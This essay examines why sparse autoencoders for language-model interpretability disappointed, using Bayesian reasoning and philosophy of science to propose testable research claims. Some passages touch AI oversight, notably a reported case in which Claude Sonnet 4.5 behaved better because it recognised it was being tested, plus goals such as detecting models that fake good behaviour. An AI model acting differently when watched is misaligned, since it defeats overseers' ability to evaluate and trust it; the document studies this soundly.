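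Comparison with famous cases is less encouraging than it seems, because they overrepresent ideas that succeeded, as do lists of once-dismissed fields. As an invented example, suppose researchers doubt 1,000 ideas and 20 eventually succeed. If 15 of the successes and 5 of the 980 failures become famous, three quarters of the famous ideas will have succeeded, compared with 2% of all the doubted ideas. Late successes do show that a long wait doesn't prove an idea wrong, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend built a much stronger argument on them.

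The same problem affects the comparison with height, depression and LIGO. All three had clear outcomes and are well known partly because the evidence was unusually good, so the checks probably look more reliable here than they would in an ordinary dispute. The 18 depression genes are a small exception, because the researchers chose them by how often they had been studied, regardless of the results. None of the 18 proposed links to depression held up, but they all rested on much the same assumption, so they are closer to one failure than to 18 independent ones.

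A fairer test of the checks would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the methods that a field's review articles called promising but disappointing in 1995. People who don't know what became of these methods could apply the checks using only papers from that year, write down a probability of success for each method, and then look up the results.

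## Combine the evidence

Most of the results from the earlier checks fit more than one explanation of why SAEs disappointed. To combine them, we have to ask how likely each result would have been under each explanation.

### Likelihood ratios

For two explanations, A and B, the likelihood ratio of a result is

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

The new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. If the result was equally likely under A and B, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however dramatic the result.

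Researchers disagree about the likelihood ratio of DeepMind's result. In the discussion under the team's post, Marks wrote that even if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly, a probe on a few latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. If so, a probe using a perfect SAE might well have underperformed the dense probe too, and the result is weak evidence about the quality of DeepMind's SAEs.

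A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account by Kantamneni and Engels, made a similar argument about the 113 datasets. Kantamneni and Engels had used the same layer for every task. In that layer, the model may not represent the concept along any single direction, or the concept may be a mixture of many features. A dense probe can still combine dozens of weakly related features, which a probe on a few latents can't do. The commenter suggested letting each method choose among several layers. Someone replied that this could matter in principle but probably wouldn't change much.

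Nanda replied to Marks that the size of the gap mattered. He would have been happy with SAEs that came close to the probe, but he took a large gap as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good SAE has a 90% chance of losing to a dense probe and a bad one has a 95% chance. A loss then favours "bad" by a ratio of only 1.06. Suppose also that a good SAE has a 20% chance of losing by a wide margin and a bad one has a 60% chance. A wide loss then favours "bad" by a ratio of 3. Recording only which method won would discard most of that evidence. Nanda added that his own team disagreed about how much to conclude from the experiment.

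### The observations so far

In this table, a plus means the observation is more likely if the explanation is the main cause of the disappointment. A minus means it is less likely, and a blank means its likelihood is about the same. The marks are judgements, and others might reasonably change a few.

| Observation | Immature tool | Faulty test | False core assumption | Over-promise | What it leaves open |
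|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs lost to linear probes | | | | | Almost everything |
| Most SAE designs missed planted features | + | | | | Whether real models have such features |
| Training on chat data closed half the gap | + | | | | Whether the other half can be closed |
| Internal scores improved without downstream gains | − | | + | + | Whether the internal scores measure anything useful |
| A perfect SAE scored below trained ones on SCR | | + | | | Why SAEs lost on tests that didn't use SCR |
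| Better-chosen latents steered almost as well as LoRA | + | + | | | Whether steering can ever beat prompting |
| Retrained SAEs shared under half their latents | + | | + | | Which of the two is responsible |
| Dates and temperatures form curves | | | + | | Whether concepts like harmful intent do too |
| Publicity was bolder than the technical papers | | | | + | Why SAEs did worse than the baseline |

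The row people argue about most has no marks because we would expect a loss under all four explanations. Some researchers have set similar limits on their own results. Kantamneni and colleagues write that they can't discount the usefulness of SAEs on other tasks, and Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

The row on internal scores needs the most care. Kantamneni and Engels report that newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, but any improvement in probing was marginal at best and not statistically significant. In *SAEBench* (2025), however, Matryoshka SAEs were much better than other designs at keeping features separate. Smith and colleagues found this design encouraging because a fairly small change to the loss seemed to make substantial progress on known faults.

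However, some scores will nearly always improve if researchers use enough of them. Chanin found that when different metrics ranked the same SAEs, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 if the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08 if they were similar. If a new design is no better than the old one and has an even chance of beating it on each of ten unrelated scores, it has a 99.9% chance of beating it on at least one. An improved score is therefore better evidence if the researchers named that score beforehand.

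### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. Each starting probability is the probability that one explanation is the *main* cause, so together they add up to 1. The disappointing results are about equally likely under all four explanations, so they don't change these probabilities.

| | Immature tool | Faulty test | False core assumption | Over-promise |
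|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of failure on planted features | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Probability after that result** | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of better internal scores without downstream gains | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Probability after both results** | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If immaturity is the main cause, the tool has serious faults that should show up on artificial data, so the chance of failure there is high. A tool that disappointed for another reason may or may not have such faults. To update, we multiply each starting probability by the chance below it, which gives 0.24, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.10. We then divide each product by their sum, 0.50, to get the next row.

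The second result counts against immaturity, because users should notice some benefit if researchers are repairing the faults that matter. Dividing the products (0.096, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.12) by their sum, 0.396, gives the last row. Immaturity was the leading explanation after the first result but is now less likely than it was at the start.

A false core assumption and over-promising end up with the same probability because each result was equally likely under both. More results of the same kind would not help distinguish them. A result about the shape of concepts in a model might, since publicity has no effect on whether the model represents the days of the week as a circle.

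The conclusion also depends heavily on the figure of 0.2. Someone who distrusts the internal scores, as Chanin's audit gives them reason to, might say that a tool on its way to success has a 50% chance of improving on those scores without yet helping users. Replacing 0.2 with 0.5 gives immaturity a probability of 0.44 and the other explanations 0.11, 0.22 and 0.22, so immaturity is again the most likely explanation. The order changes at 0.25, and nobody can estimate such a number to within 0.05. Two people could therefore recommend opposite plans even if this number is all they disagree about. They could look for evidence by checking how often other tools' internal scores improved for years before users benefited.

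### The letter in the desk

After several versions of a tool have failed, supporters may feel that success must be close, while critics feel that the whole idea is failing. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows how both can be right.

You are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely to hold the letter, and you open them one by one. The solution in Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* adds two imaginary drawers, which are locked and stand for everywhere else. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After *n* empty ones, 10 − *n* remain, and you can open 8 − *n* of them:

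$$P(\text{in the desk}) = \frac{8-n}{10-n} \qquad P(\text{in the next drawer}) = \frac{1}{10-n}$$

| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this problem and a similar one about waiting for a bus. Only 12 realised that the long-term chance falls while the chance for the next step rises, and none gave the right numbers. In two thirds of the answers, the students kept one of the probabilities fixed. One wrote that the chance of the letter being in the desk was 80%, "and that's it!" When the researchers drew the two locked drawers for another 54 students, 18 solved the desk problem, but none of them then solved the bus problem.

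Suppose the desk is a research direction and its eight drawers are possible repairs to a tool, exactly one of which will work if the direction is sound. After four failed repairs, a team should think the direction is less likely to be sound, but the fifth repair is more likely to work, than it did at the start. If the first repair was worth trying for its own chance of success, so is the fifth, provided that every repair takes the same time and money and success is always worth the same. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) reaches a related conclusion in an economic model with several research projects, only one of which can succeed. In that model, the best policy once a search has begun is to continue until it succeeds, although it may never succeed.

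But repairing a tool is less orderly than searching drawers. Researchers usually try the most promising ideas first, and a new version may repeat an old fault, which is like reopening a drawer. Falk and colleagues work out the case of a searcher who forgets which drawers they have searched. They also suggest studying a searcher who can overlook the letter, just as a test can miss a tool's success. This table shows how each change affects the search. In the second row, the chances for the eight drawers are 30%, 20%, 10%, 8%, 5%, 4%, 2% and 1%, which still add up to 80%.

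| Kind of search | Letter is in the desk, after four failures | Chance of success at the next drawer, at first and after four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.67 | 0.10 → 0.17 |
| Likeliest drawers first | 0.38 | 0.30 → 0.16 |
| Searcher forgets which drawers were empty | 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.09 |
| Searcher overlooks the letter a quarter of the time | 0.71 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Trying the best ideas first is probably the most realistic of these, and it removes the reason to grow more optimistic about the next version. For a research tool, the number of drawers is also unknown. In the desk, the chance of success with the next drawer rises because fewer drawers remain, but supporters of a tool can think of a new repair whenever an old one fails. Finally, the 80% came from experience with the assistant, and nobody has a comparable record for research directions.

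The comparison with searching a desk is too pessimistic, because a version of a tool can partly succeed, while a drawer either holds the letter or doesn't. For example, the extra training on chat data closed half the gap. Researchers can also learn from a failed version which repair to try next, but finding one drawer empty doesn't help you choose among the rest.

### Counting the same evidence twice

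Smith and colleagues changed course because of other groups' negative results as well as their own. Combining evidence this way makes sense only to the extent that the results are independent.

DeepMind's experiment and the study of 113 datasets shared a few team members, and both used SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. Kantamneni and Engels also did their research under Nanda in MATS, a mentoring programme. The two studies are less closely linked than they could have been, because Kantamneni and Engels repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Gemma model.

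An invented example shows how much it can matter that studies share a collection of SAEs. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a collection is a bad batch, in which case SAEs lose in every study that uses it. Otherwise, SAEs lose 20% of the time if the method is good and 80% of the time if it is bad. One loss favours a bad method over a good one by a ratio of 0.85 to 0.40, or 2.1. Two losses from separate collections raise the ratio to 4.5, but two from the same collection raise it to only 2.6. After ten losses in a row from the same collection, the ratio falls to 1.3, because a bad batch has become the most likely reason for them. Training new SAEs, preferably on a different model, would then provide stronger evidence than trying an eleventh dataset.

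### Treating the explanations as rivals

Several explanations can be true together, as Smith and colleagues suspected, and treating them as mutually exclusive can make one look disproved when it isn't. Suppose an immature tool and a false core assumption each have a 50% chance, independently, and either is enough to cause disappointing results, which nothing else can cause. After disappointing results, the chance of each rises to 67%. If researchers then discover that the tool is immature, the chance that the assumption is false drops back to 50%, because the immature tool is enough to explain the results. Someone who treated the two explanations as mutually exclusive would wrongly put that chance at zero.

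In the worked example, 0.30 is the probability that a false core assumption is the main cause of the disappointing results. The probability that the assumption is false at all must be higher, because it could be false even if another fault did more damage. Anyone planning to build more tools on the same assumption needs to estimate this higher probability.

### Results that nobody publishes

Researchers publish negative results less often or less prominently than positive ones. DeepMind released its findings as a list of "snippets" that the team didn't think would suit a paper. In the same discussion as Marks, another commenter described tests from 2023, when SAEs for language models were just appearing. Linear probes classified well in those tests, but their directions were useless for steering. Subtracting one class's average activations from the other's worked well for both. The results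 appeared only as one figure in a paper on a different subject, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they had deserved their own paper. With one, people who built SAEs in the following years would have known sooner which baseline to beat.

Selection also happens within a project. Kantamneni and Engels first compared the best test scores of each method, and were excited that SAEs seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they instead chose the method by its validation score, they could no longer reliably pick the winner, and they concluded that the wins were probably luck. They admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win", and a less careful team might have published the first result.

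When researchers publish wins more often than losses, a published win is weaker evidence than it looks and a published loss is stronger. Suppose a useful tool beats its baseline in 60% of comparisons and a poor one in 30%, and researchers publish 90% of wins and 30% of losses. A reader who ignores the selection would double the odds that the tool is useful after each published win. But wins make up 82% of the published results for a useful tool and 56% for a poor one, so a published win should multiply the odds by only 1.45. A published loss should multiply the odds by 0.42 instead of 0.57.

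For SAEs, the bias toward positive results may have weakened or even reversed. A moderator featured DeepMind's post on the forum partly because it reported negative results. Once a dispute is well known, a clear failure may attract more readers than a modest success, so correcting for the bias as one would have in 2023 may be wrong in 2026.

### Choosing the next experiment

A good experiment takes few resources and has at least one likely outcome that would change what researchers do. Suppose a team must spend the next year either repairing SAEs or working on another method. Repairing SAEs is worth 10 if immaturity is the main cause and nothing otherwise, while the other method is worth 4 either way. At the worked example's probability of 0.24, repairs have an expected value of 2.4, so the team should choose the other method. An experiment would change that choice only if it raised the probability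 above 0.40.

Before deciding, the team could repair one fault and repeat the original test. Suppose the repeat has an 80% chance of success if immaturity is the main cause and a 10% chance if it isn't. Success would raise the probability that immaturity is the main cause to 0.72, and the team would continue with SAEs. Failure would lower it to 0.07, and the team would switch. Because the team can choose after seeing the result, the expected value of its year rises from 4 to about 4.85, so the experiment is worth doing if the time and resources it uses would reduce that value by less than 0.85.

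Another experiment might have a 50% chance of success if immaturity is the main cause and a 30% chance otherwise. Even a success would raise the probability that immaturity is the main cause only to 0.34. The team would learn something, but it would switch either way, so the experiment isn't worth running for this decision, even if it takes only an afternoon.

By this standard, another set of harmful prompts for the same SAEs would be a poor choice, since we would expect another loss under all four explanations. A commenter in the discussion with Marks suggested a better test, which is to predict what the model itself will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after it has read part of the prompt. The model may have a concept that nearly matches what people mean by harmful intent but differs in some cases. An SAE that captured this concept could do badly on human labels and still predict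 refusals well. In that case, improving the dictionary would not help with human labels, and the SAE would be more useful for studying the model's own behaviour. If the SAE also predicted refusals badly, while a dense probe predicted them well, the SAE would more likely be the problem. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because researchers can get the labels from the model's own responses.

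Anyone with a new SAE design can also start with the frozen controls. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU to train each SAE on 500 million tokens, so a team can find out within days whether its design clearly beats versions with random parts. If it doesn't, the team can change the design or the metric before spending months comparing SAEs with probes. If it does, DeepMind's test is the natural next step. Smith and colleagues chose their task with the expectation that, even if SAEs failed, it could serve as a benchmark for later versions.

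## Decide when "not yet" can no longer be proved wrong

A benchmark for later versions of a tool helps only if supporters say beforehand which scores would count against their view. Often they say after each failure that the tool isn't ready yet. They may be right each time, but the claim can't be proved wrong if they would keep making it regardless of the results, how good the tool became, or how much time had passed.

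### The price of a safe claim

Suppose each new version of a tool has the same chance *h* of succeeding. The chance that *n* versions in a row fail is then

$$(1-h)^n$$

| Chance that each version succeeds | Chance of five failures in a row | Failures needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 14 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 149 |

Five failures cast serious doubt on a supporter's claim that each version has a 50% chance of success. A supporter who said 2% should have expected those failures, and should expect the sixth version to fail too. If each version takes a year, nobody will live long enough to see the 2% estimate refuted, but hardly anyone could have a good reason to pay for the next version either. If success is worth 100 and each version costs 10, a version with a 20% chance of success is worth building because its expected value is 20, but one with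 a 2% chance is not, because its expected value is 2.

Most supporters are unsure of *h*. Take someone who starts out thinking that 0.2 and 0.02 are equally likely, and so gives the first version an 11% chance. After two failures, 0.2 has become less likely and the chance for the next version is about 9%. At a cost of 10 it is no longer worth building, although this person still thinks the tool could work and has seen nothing that refutes it. (In the problem of the letter in the desk, the chance for the next attempt rose after each failure, but only because the number of drawers was fixed.)

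A supporter who moves from 0.2 to 0.02 after some failures may be reasoning well, but should then ask for a much smaller budget.

### Popper on rescuing a theory

In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from its imitations, Popper (1962) recalled telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that this case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

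Popper argued that Adler could have explained any case, so the thousand cases had confirmed nothing. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place, and the eclipse observations of 1919 could have shown that they didn't.

Popper knew that people can always save a theory from a bad result by adding an ad hoc assumption. He thought this destroyed the theory's scientific status, or at least lowered it. To prevent this, he wanted scientists to agree in advance which observations would refute the theory.

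Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value. He thought Adler and Freud had seen some things correctly, and that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of myths. An unfalsifiable "not yet" may therefore be true, and may later become testable. Until then, its supporters can't cite the tool's successes as evidence for it, since no failure would have counted against it.

A strict ban on ad hoc assumptions would have ruled out the prediction of Neptune. The philosopher Worrall points out that astronomers proposed the planet specifically to remove the conflict between Newton's theory and the orbit of Uranus, which makes it ad hoc in the plain sense. He also describes Popper's test, under which a change is legitimate if it increases the theory's content. The Neptune hypothesis passes because astronomers could use it to work out where to point a telescope. *Popper, Refutation and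 'Avoidance' of Refutation* goes further. It calls Popper's fear of ad hoc hypotheses unfounded and argues that the Neptune hypothesis was rational to consider at the time.

### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing time limit

Imre Lakatos built on the idea of extra content in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). He argued that we should judge a series of theories, each of which modifies the one before to deal with a difficulty. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts a new and unexpected fact. It is also empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out to be right. Lakatos calls a series degenerating if it isn't both. One of his examples is a theory that Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed in 1924, whose new predictions all turned out to be wrong.

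We can apply this standard to the excuses for SAEs. DeepMind suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat data, which implied that training on chats would help. It did, closing about half the gap. Lakatos might have given this successful prediction little credit, since it isn't surprising that relevant data help. Another explanation, that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, could account for the rest of the gap, but by itself it predicts nothing new. It would make a new prediction if its supporters added that an SAE should do better at forecasting the model's own refusals.

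Lakatos did not want one failure, or even several, to end a programme. He thought scientists can recognise an experiment as decisive only in hindsight, once a rival programme has explained the result better. He also thought they should be lenient with young programmes. He even quoted Popper's admission that without some stubbornness people would abandon theories before finding out how strong they were.

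In the same volume, Paul Feyerabend asked how long the lenient period lasts. A programme that appears to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so the standard has no practical force without a time limit. But whatever the limit, one can ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that the standard was either empty or open to much the same objection Lakatos had made to quick refutations.

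Lakatos replied in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", the second chapter of *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He accepted that scientists could not use his standard to decide when to quit. He said people may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it has done and don't deceive themselves about the risk. But he added that journals may refuse to publish their papers and foundations may refuse to fund their work.

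This works for a scientist who needs nobody's permission. It is less helpful to the foundation, which has to decide this year and still has no deadline for the programme. The foundation can set one despite Feyerabend's objection, because it only needs to judge when the next version is no longer worth its cost, not when the programme has become false. A rough estimate of that is better than none. Any particular deadline will be somewhat arbitrary, but it can still be useful, as the due date on a loan is.

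### Accepting a claim and pursuing it

Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as the best one available, and pursuing it, which means working on it to see what it can do. According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan held that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is progressing faster than any of its rivals.

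For example, suppose an established method solves 80 of 100 standard problems, up from 79 two years ago, and a new method solves 30, up from 10. Anyone who needs a problem solved today should use the established method, but a researcher can reasonably work on the new one. Much of the disagreement over SAEs disappears once people say whether they are choosing a method to use now or one to research. Someone can consistently recommend using a linear probe to detect harmful prompts and continuing to try to improve SAEs.

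von Eckardt criticises the rule, with the dispute over cognitive science in mind. One difficulty is easy to see in the example. The new method may have solved the 20 easiest problems and be about to stall. Another is that somebody has to choose the problems. By internal scores, SAEs have progressed quickly for three years, and by their results against probes they have hardly progressed at all. A supporter who appeals to the rate of progress therefore has to say at what, and that choice needs to come before the results.

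### Supersymmetry and the moving threshold

Supersymmetry is a theory in particle physics in which every known particle has a partner. The partner must be heavier than the original, or physicists would have seen it long ago. The theory appealed to physicists partly because it explained why the Higgs boson is so light. In the standard theory, quantum effects would make the Higgs enormously heavy unless several large numbers happened to cancel almost exactly. The partners would cancel these effects automatically, but only if they were not too heavy. Many physicists therefore expected to find them at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

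The Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts. By the early 2020s, its searches had ruled out gluinos, the partners of the particles that hold quarks together, up to about 2.3 TeV in the simplest scenarios. (A proton's mass is about 0.001 TeV.) An older calculation had suggested gluinos should be lighter than about 0.35 TeV. The coincidence needed to keep the Higgs light grows roughly with the square of the partners' mass, so by that reckoning it had become about 43 times as severe as at the older limit. It never became impossible, so no result refuted the theory outright.

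Some physicists thought this had gone on long enough. Joseph Lykken and Maria Spiropulu warned in 2014 that another run that found no partners would leave the field in a crisis. Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that the dislike of such coincidences had always been a matter of taste. If she is right, we learn little about supersymmetry from the LHC's failure to find partners, but there was also never a good reason to expect them within its reach.

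Others defended the theory. The Higgs boson was light enough for the simplest supersymmetric models, which a mass much above 135 times that of a proton would have ruled out. Howard Baer, Vernon Barger and Michael Savoy argued in 2015 that the older calculation had exaggerated the coincidence by treating related quantities as independent. They put the upper limit on the gluino's mass at about 4 TeV in one class of models and 7 TeV in a broader one.

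Baer and his colleagues did what Popper asked for, even though they raised the limit more than tenfold after searches had passed the old one. They gave a technical reason that others could check, and said in their subtitle that they would explain how to disprove the theory at these energies. They also predicted that the Higgs boson's partners would be lighter than about 0.35 TeV, so the revised claim could be disproved without a much bigger collider, although these particles would be hard to detect. Someone who says only that supersymmetric partners must be heavier than expected has made no such prediction, since supersymmetry in general sets no limit on their mass that a collider could reach.

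LIGO's physicists had a firmer threshold because they estimated it from neutron stars that astronomers had already observed. The threshold for supersymmetry came from an argument about which theories are plausible. When experiments didn't find the particles, theorists could revise the argument, and they disagreed about whether they should.

At a meeting in Copenhagen in 2000, a group of theorists made a written bet, for bottles of cognac, on whether the LHC would find supersymmetry by a set date. They extended the deadline after the machine started late, and in 2016 those who had bet on discovery handed over the cognac. The bet did not commit anyone to changing what they worked on.

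### "Something new today"

Smith and colleagues proposed a way to test SAEs without waiting for the distant goal. They argued that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious tasks, such as finding out whether a model is faking its good behaviour, "they should enable us to do something new today". Their experiment on harmful intent was one attempt to find something new, and they would have accepted an SAE that didn't beat the baseline but came close while working in a very different way.

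The argument depends on three premises. The first is that a tool becomes useful gradually, so a version halfway to the goal can already do something. The second is that the researchers tried the tasks where this partial usefulness would appear first. The third is that the baseline left room for improvement, which was doubtful in this case because the dense probe scored 0.999 out of 1.

Critics are most likely to attack the premise about gradual growth, since some tools are useless until they pass a threshold. The early LIGO detected no waves at all. We can see how a threshold might arise for SAEs by supposing that an audit succeeds only if the SAE finds all ten of the features involved in some behaviour, and that it finds each one independently with probability *p*. The audit then succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰:

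| Chance of finding each feature | Chance that the audit succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

An SAE could improve from 0.50 to 0.80 and an auditor would barely notice, but someone who needs only one feature, for steering or a simple detector, would notice easily. So the argument from "something new today" is fairly strong for promises about single concepts but weak for the more ambitious promises that depend on a complete dictionary.

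Anyone who makes this objection also has to say how good the tool must become. In the years before LIGO's first detection, physicists could measure how far away the detectors could pick up a merger, and they knew what distance would be enough. In the table, *p* is the equivalent measure. For real SAEs, researchers mostly tracked how accurately the SAEs reconstruct activations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by the same team, asks "What error do we need" but doesn't answer the question. Without an answer, researchers can see the error fall for years and not know whether the tool is approaching a threshold.

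### Proxy tasks and two-week limits

In that post, the team explains how it now tries to avoid fooling itself. Each project has a distant goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. Performance on the proxy task should track progress towards the goal. For instance, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, the proxy task could be an auditing game like the one of March 2025.

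Google DeepMind lets researchers follow their curiosity too, but only for a limited time, with a target of two weeks. After that, they should look for a task on which their insight makes a difference, and they must be able to describe the task without interpretability vocabulary. If they can't find one, they may take one time-limited extension, and then they should move on.

The team applies this to its own past work. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thinks it made significant tactical errors by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity. It writes that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. It learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

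Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for bad behaviour. The rate had dropped to 0%, because the model often recognised that it was in a test. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction in the activations that tracked this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better, although the DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that they would help with this sort of steering. That result counts against SAEs, but it would count more if the team had published the prediction at the time.

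One objection, which Google DeepMind raises itself, is that researchers can succeed at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would pass a careless test but miss real deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how this could happen with their own task, which is sensible but relies on the judgment of people who are doing well at it. It would be safer for someone else to hold back a second task that nobody works on directly. If scores rise on the first task but not on the second, the first has stopped being a good proxy.

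Another objection is that the method penalises slow, basic science. A commenter under the post argues that nobody can work out beforehand how the greatest discoveries will be useful, and asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce useful results within ten years. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their cases don't show how often such freedom leads to discoveries. The post has a better example. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey, who leads a small team at Anthropic, spent a month or two without a clear goal studying what a chatbot's "assistant" personality is. They then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, which suggested practical tests. Under a strict two-week limit with one two-week extension, they might have stopped too early.

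Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusual access to new models and unusually good judgment about what to explore. It agrees that some of the field should do undirected work, but reports internal disagreement about how much. It also says that people can treat the two weeks as a date to check in rather than a date to quit, and that some areas need longer. This makes the limit more reasonable but also easier to ignore, so allowing only one extension is necessary to make it binding.

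yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from 2026, makes a different complaint. Researchers who study a model's internals pay for that in time and effort, but have to compete with people who just try different prompts. Only the work that wins this competition continues, whether or not anybody understands the model better as a result. yogesh gives the example of a method from Anthropic that turns a model's activations into readable text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text, and the text may describe thoughts that aren't there.

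The complaint is fair for projects that aim to produce a better method, since those do have to beat simple baselines, but less fair for projects that aim at understanding. For these, the DeepMind team accepts a surprising prediction that comes true as evidence of progress, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. Anyone who understands a model should be able to make a few predictions like that.

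Defenders of full understanding can also make "not yet" hard to disprove. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writes that reports of the programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated" and points to steady progress. But a commenter on the same post asks what would count as success. The commenter thinks success is impossible if a person must be able to hold the whole explanation in mind. Being able to answer any particular question, given enough time, is a different and easier goal. Until supporters choose between these goals, they can answer a failure at one by pointing to progress on the other. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the camps, and agrees with the pragmatic one that researchers need to ground their work in actual behaviour and data.

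### Reading a defence of SAEs

agarriga is the pen name of Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the two researchers behind the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*. He writes that SAEs "kind of work now, and promise to work quite well in the future". He is candid about their faults. They still explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, he says, and they did not help him at all in his own research, which was on small networks that people could analyse by hand.

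He suggests several repairs. An SAE could use earlier words in the text to decide which latents to activate. Researchers could train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices of latents, or keep adding latents and discard any that don't work. These repairs are concrete enough to try. But he doesn't say how much any of them should help, at what task, compared with which method or by when, so all of them could fail without contradicting anything he wrote.

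He also makes a more troubling suggestion, that concepts in language models may not be directions at all, and that SAEs will "just start working" once researchers find the right account of them. If so, even the discovery that their core assumption is false would not count against SAEs. This may be good advice to a designer, but a tool built on a different assumption is a different tool, and its success would not show that people had been right to persist with the old one.

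Part of his defence could easily be made testable. Heap and colleagues had found that SAEs looked about as interpretable on random networks as on trained ones. Garriga-Alonso blames much of this on the language models that write and score the descriptions of latents, and expects those models to improve. If he is right, trained networks should score clearly higher when the comparison is repeated with a much better language model. If the scores stay level, he will need another explanation. Anyone with access to a current model and the original SAEs could run this test.

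In Laudan's terms, he has given reasons to pursue SAEs. A short post that urges people to keep trying doesn't need a deadline, but a grant application based on it would.

### A "not yet" that can fail

To make a claim like his testable, a supporter has to fill in the parts that are missing. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | SAEs need more work. | Latents miss or blur many features, especially rare ones. |
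| Tool quality | Better SAEs | A design that scores 0.95 on SynthSAEBench, where the best in the original study scored about 0.88 |
| Measure | They will work well. | AUROC on DeepMind's unfamiliar prompts, after training on 20 labelled ones |
| Baseline | None | A dense linear probe trained on the same 20 prompts |
| Threshold | Quite well | A lead of at least 0.02, averaged over 50 random choices of the 20 prompts |
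| Date | In the future | 31 December 2028 |
| Forfeit | Nothing | The group stops seeking money for SAE-based detectors. |

The test uses only 20 labelled prompts because SAEs should help most when labels are scarce, and because a probe trained on thousands would be nearly perfect, leaving too little room for a useful improvement. Before agreeing to the threshold, the group should run the dense probe alone to check that it leaves room for an improvement of more than 0.02.

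The claim needs both a level of quality and a date, because without a date supporters could wait forever for a version that reaches that level. A date alone isn't enough either, since a delay like that of LIGO's upgrade would then count as evidence about SAEs.

The two ways of failing would mean different things. If no design scores 0.95 by the end of 2028, the repairs have gone worse than supporters expected, and we still don't know what a good SAE could do. If a design does score 0.95 and then fails to beat the probe, missing features were probably not the main reason for the earlier losses. That would be worse news for the direction. (Somebody should confirm the score on fresh artificial data, in case the designers tuned their SAE to this benchmark.)

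A supporter should also say how likely a good design is to pass if immaturity was the main problem, and how likely if it wasn't. Suppose they say 60% and 10%. Starting from even odds, a pass would raise the probability of immaturity to 86% and a failure would lower it to 31%. If they had said 15% instead of 60%, a failure would lower it only to 49%, so the test could barely count against their view.

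People most often leave out the forfeit, as the theorists in Copenhagen did. It should be something the group controls and would rather keep, and it should match the claim being tested. For example, a failure on this test would be a poor reason to stop using SAEs to explore puzzling data, because nobody tested that use.

Sceptics should also say what evidence would change their minds. Smith and colleagues could imagine returning to SAEs after "significant progress on some of their core issues", but they did not say how much progress would be significant. They could adopt the table unchanged and agree to reconsider SAEs if a design passes.

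### Evasion and honest revision

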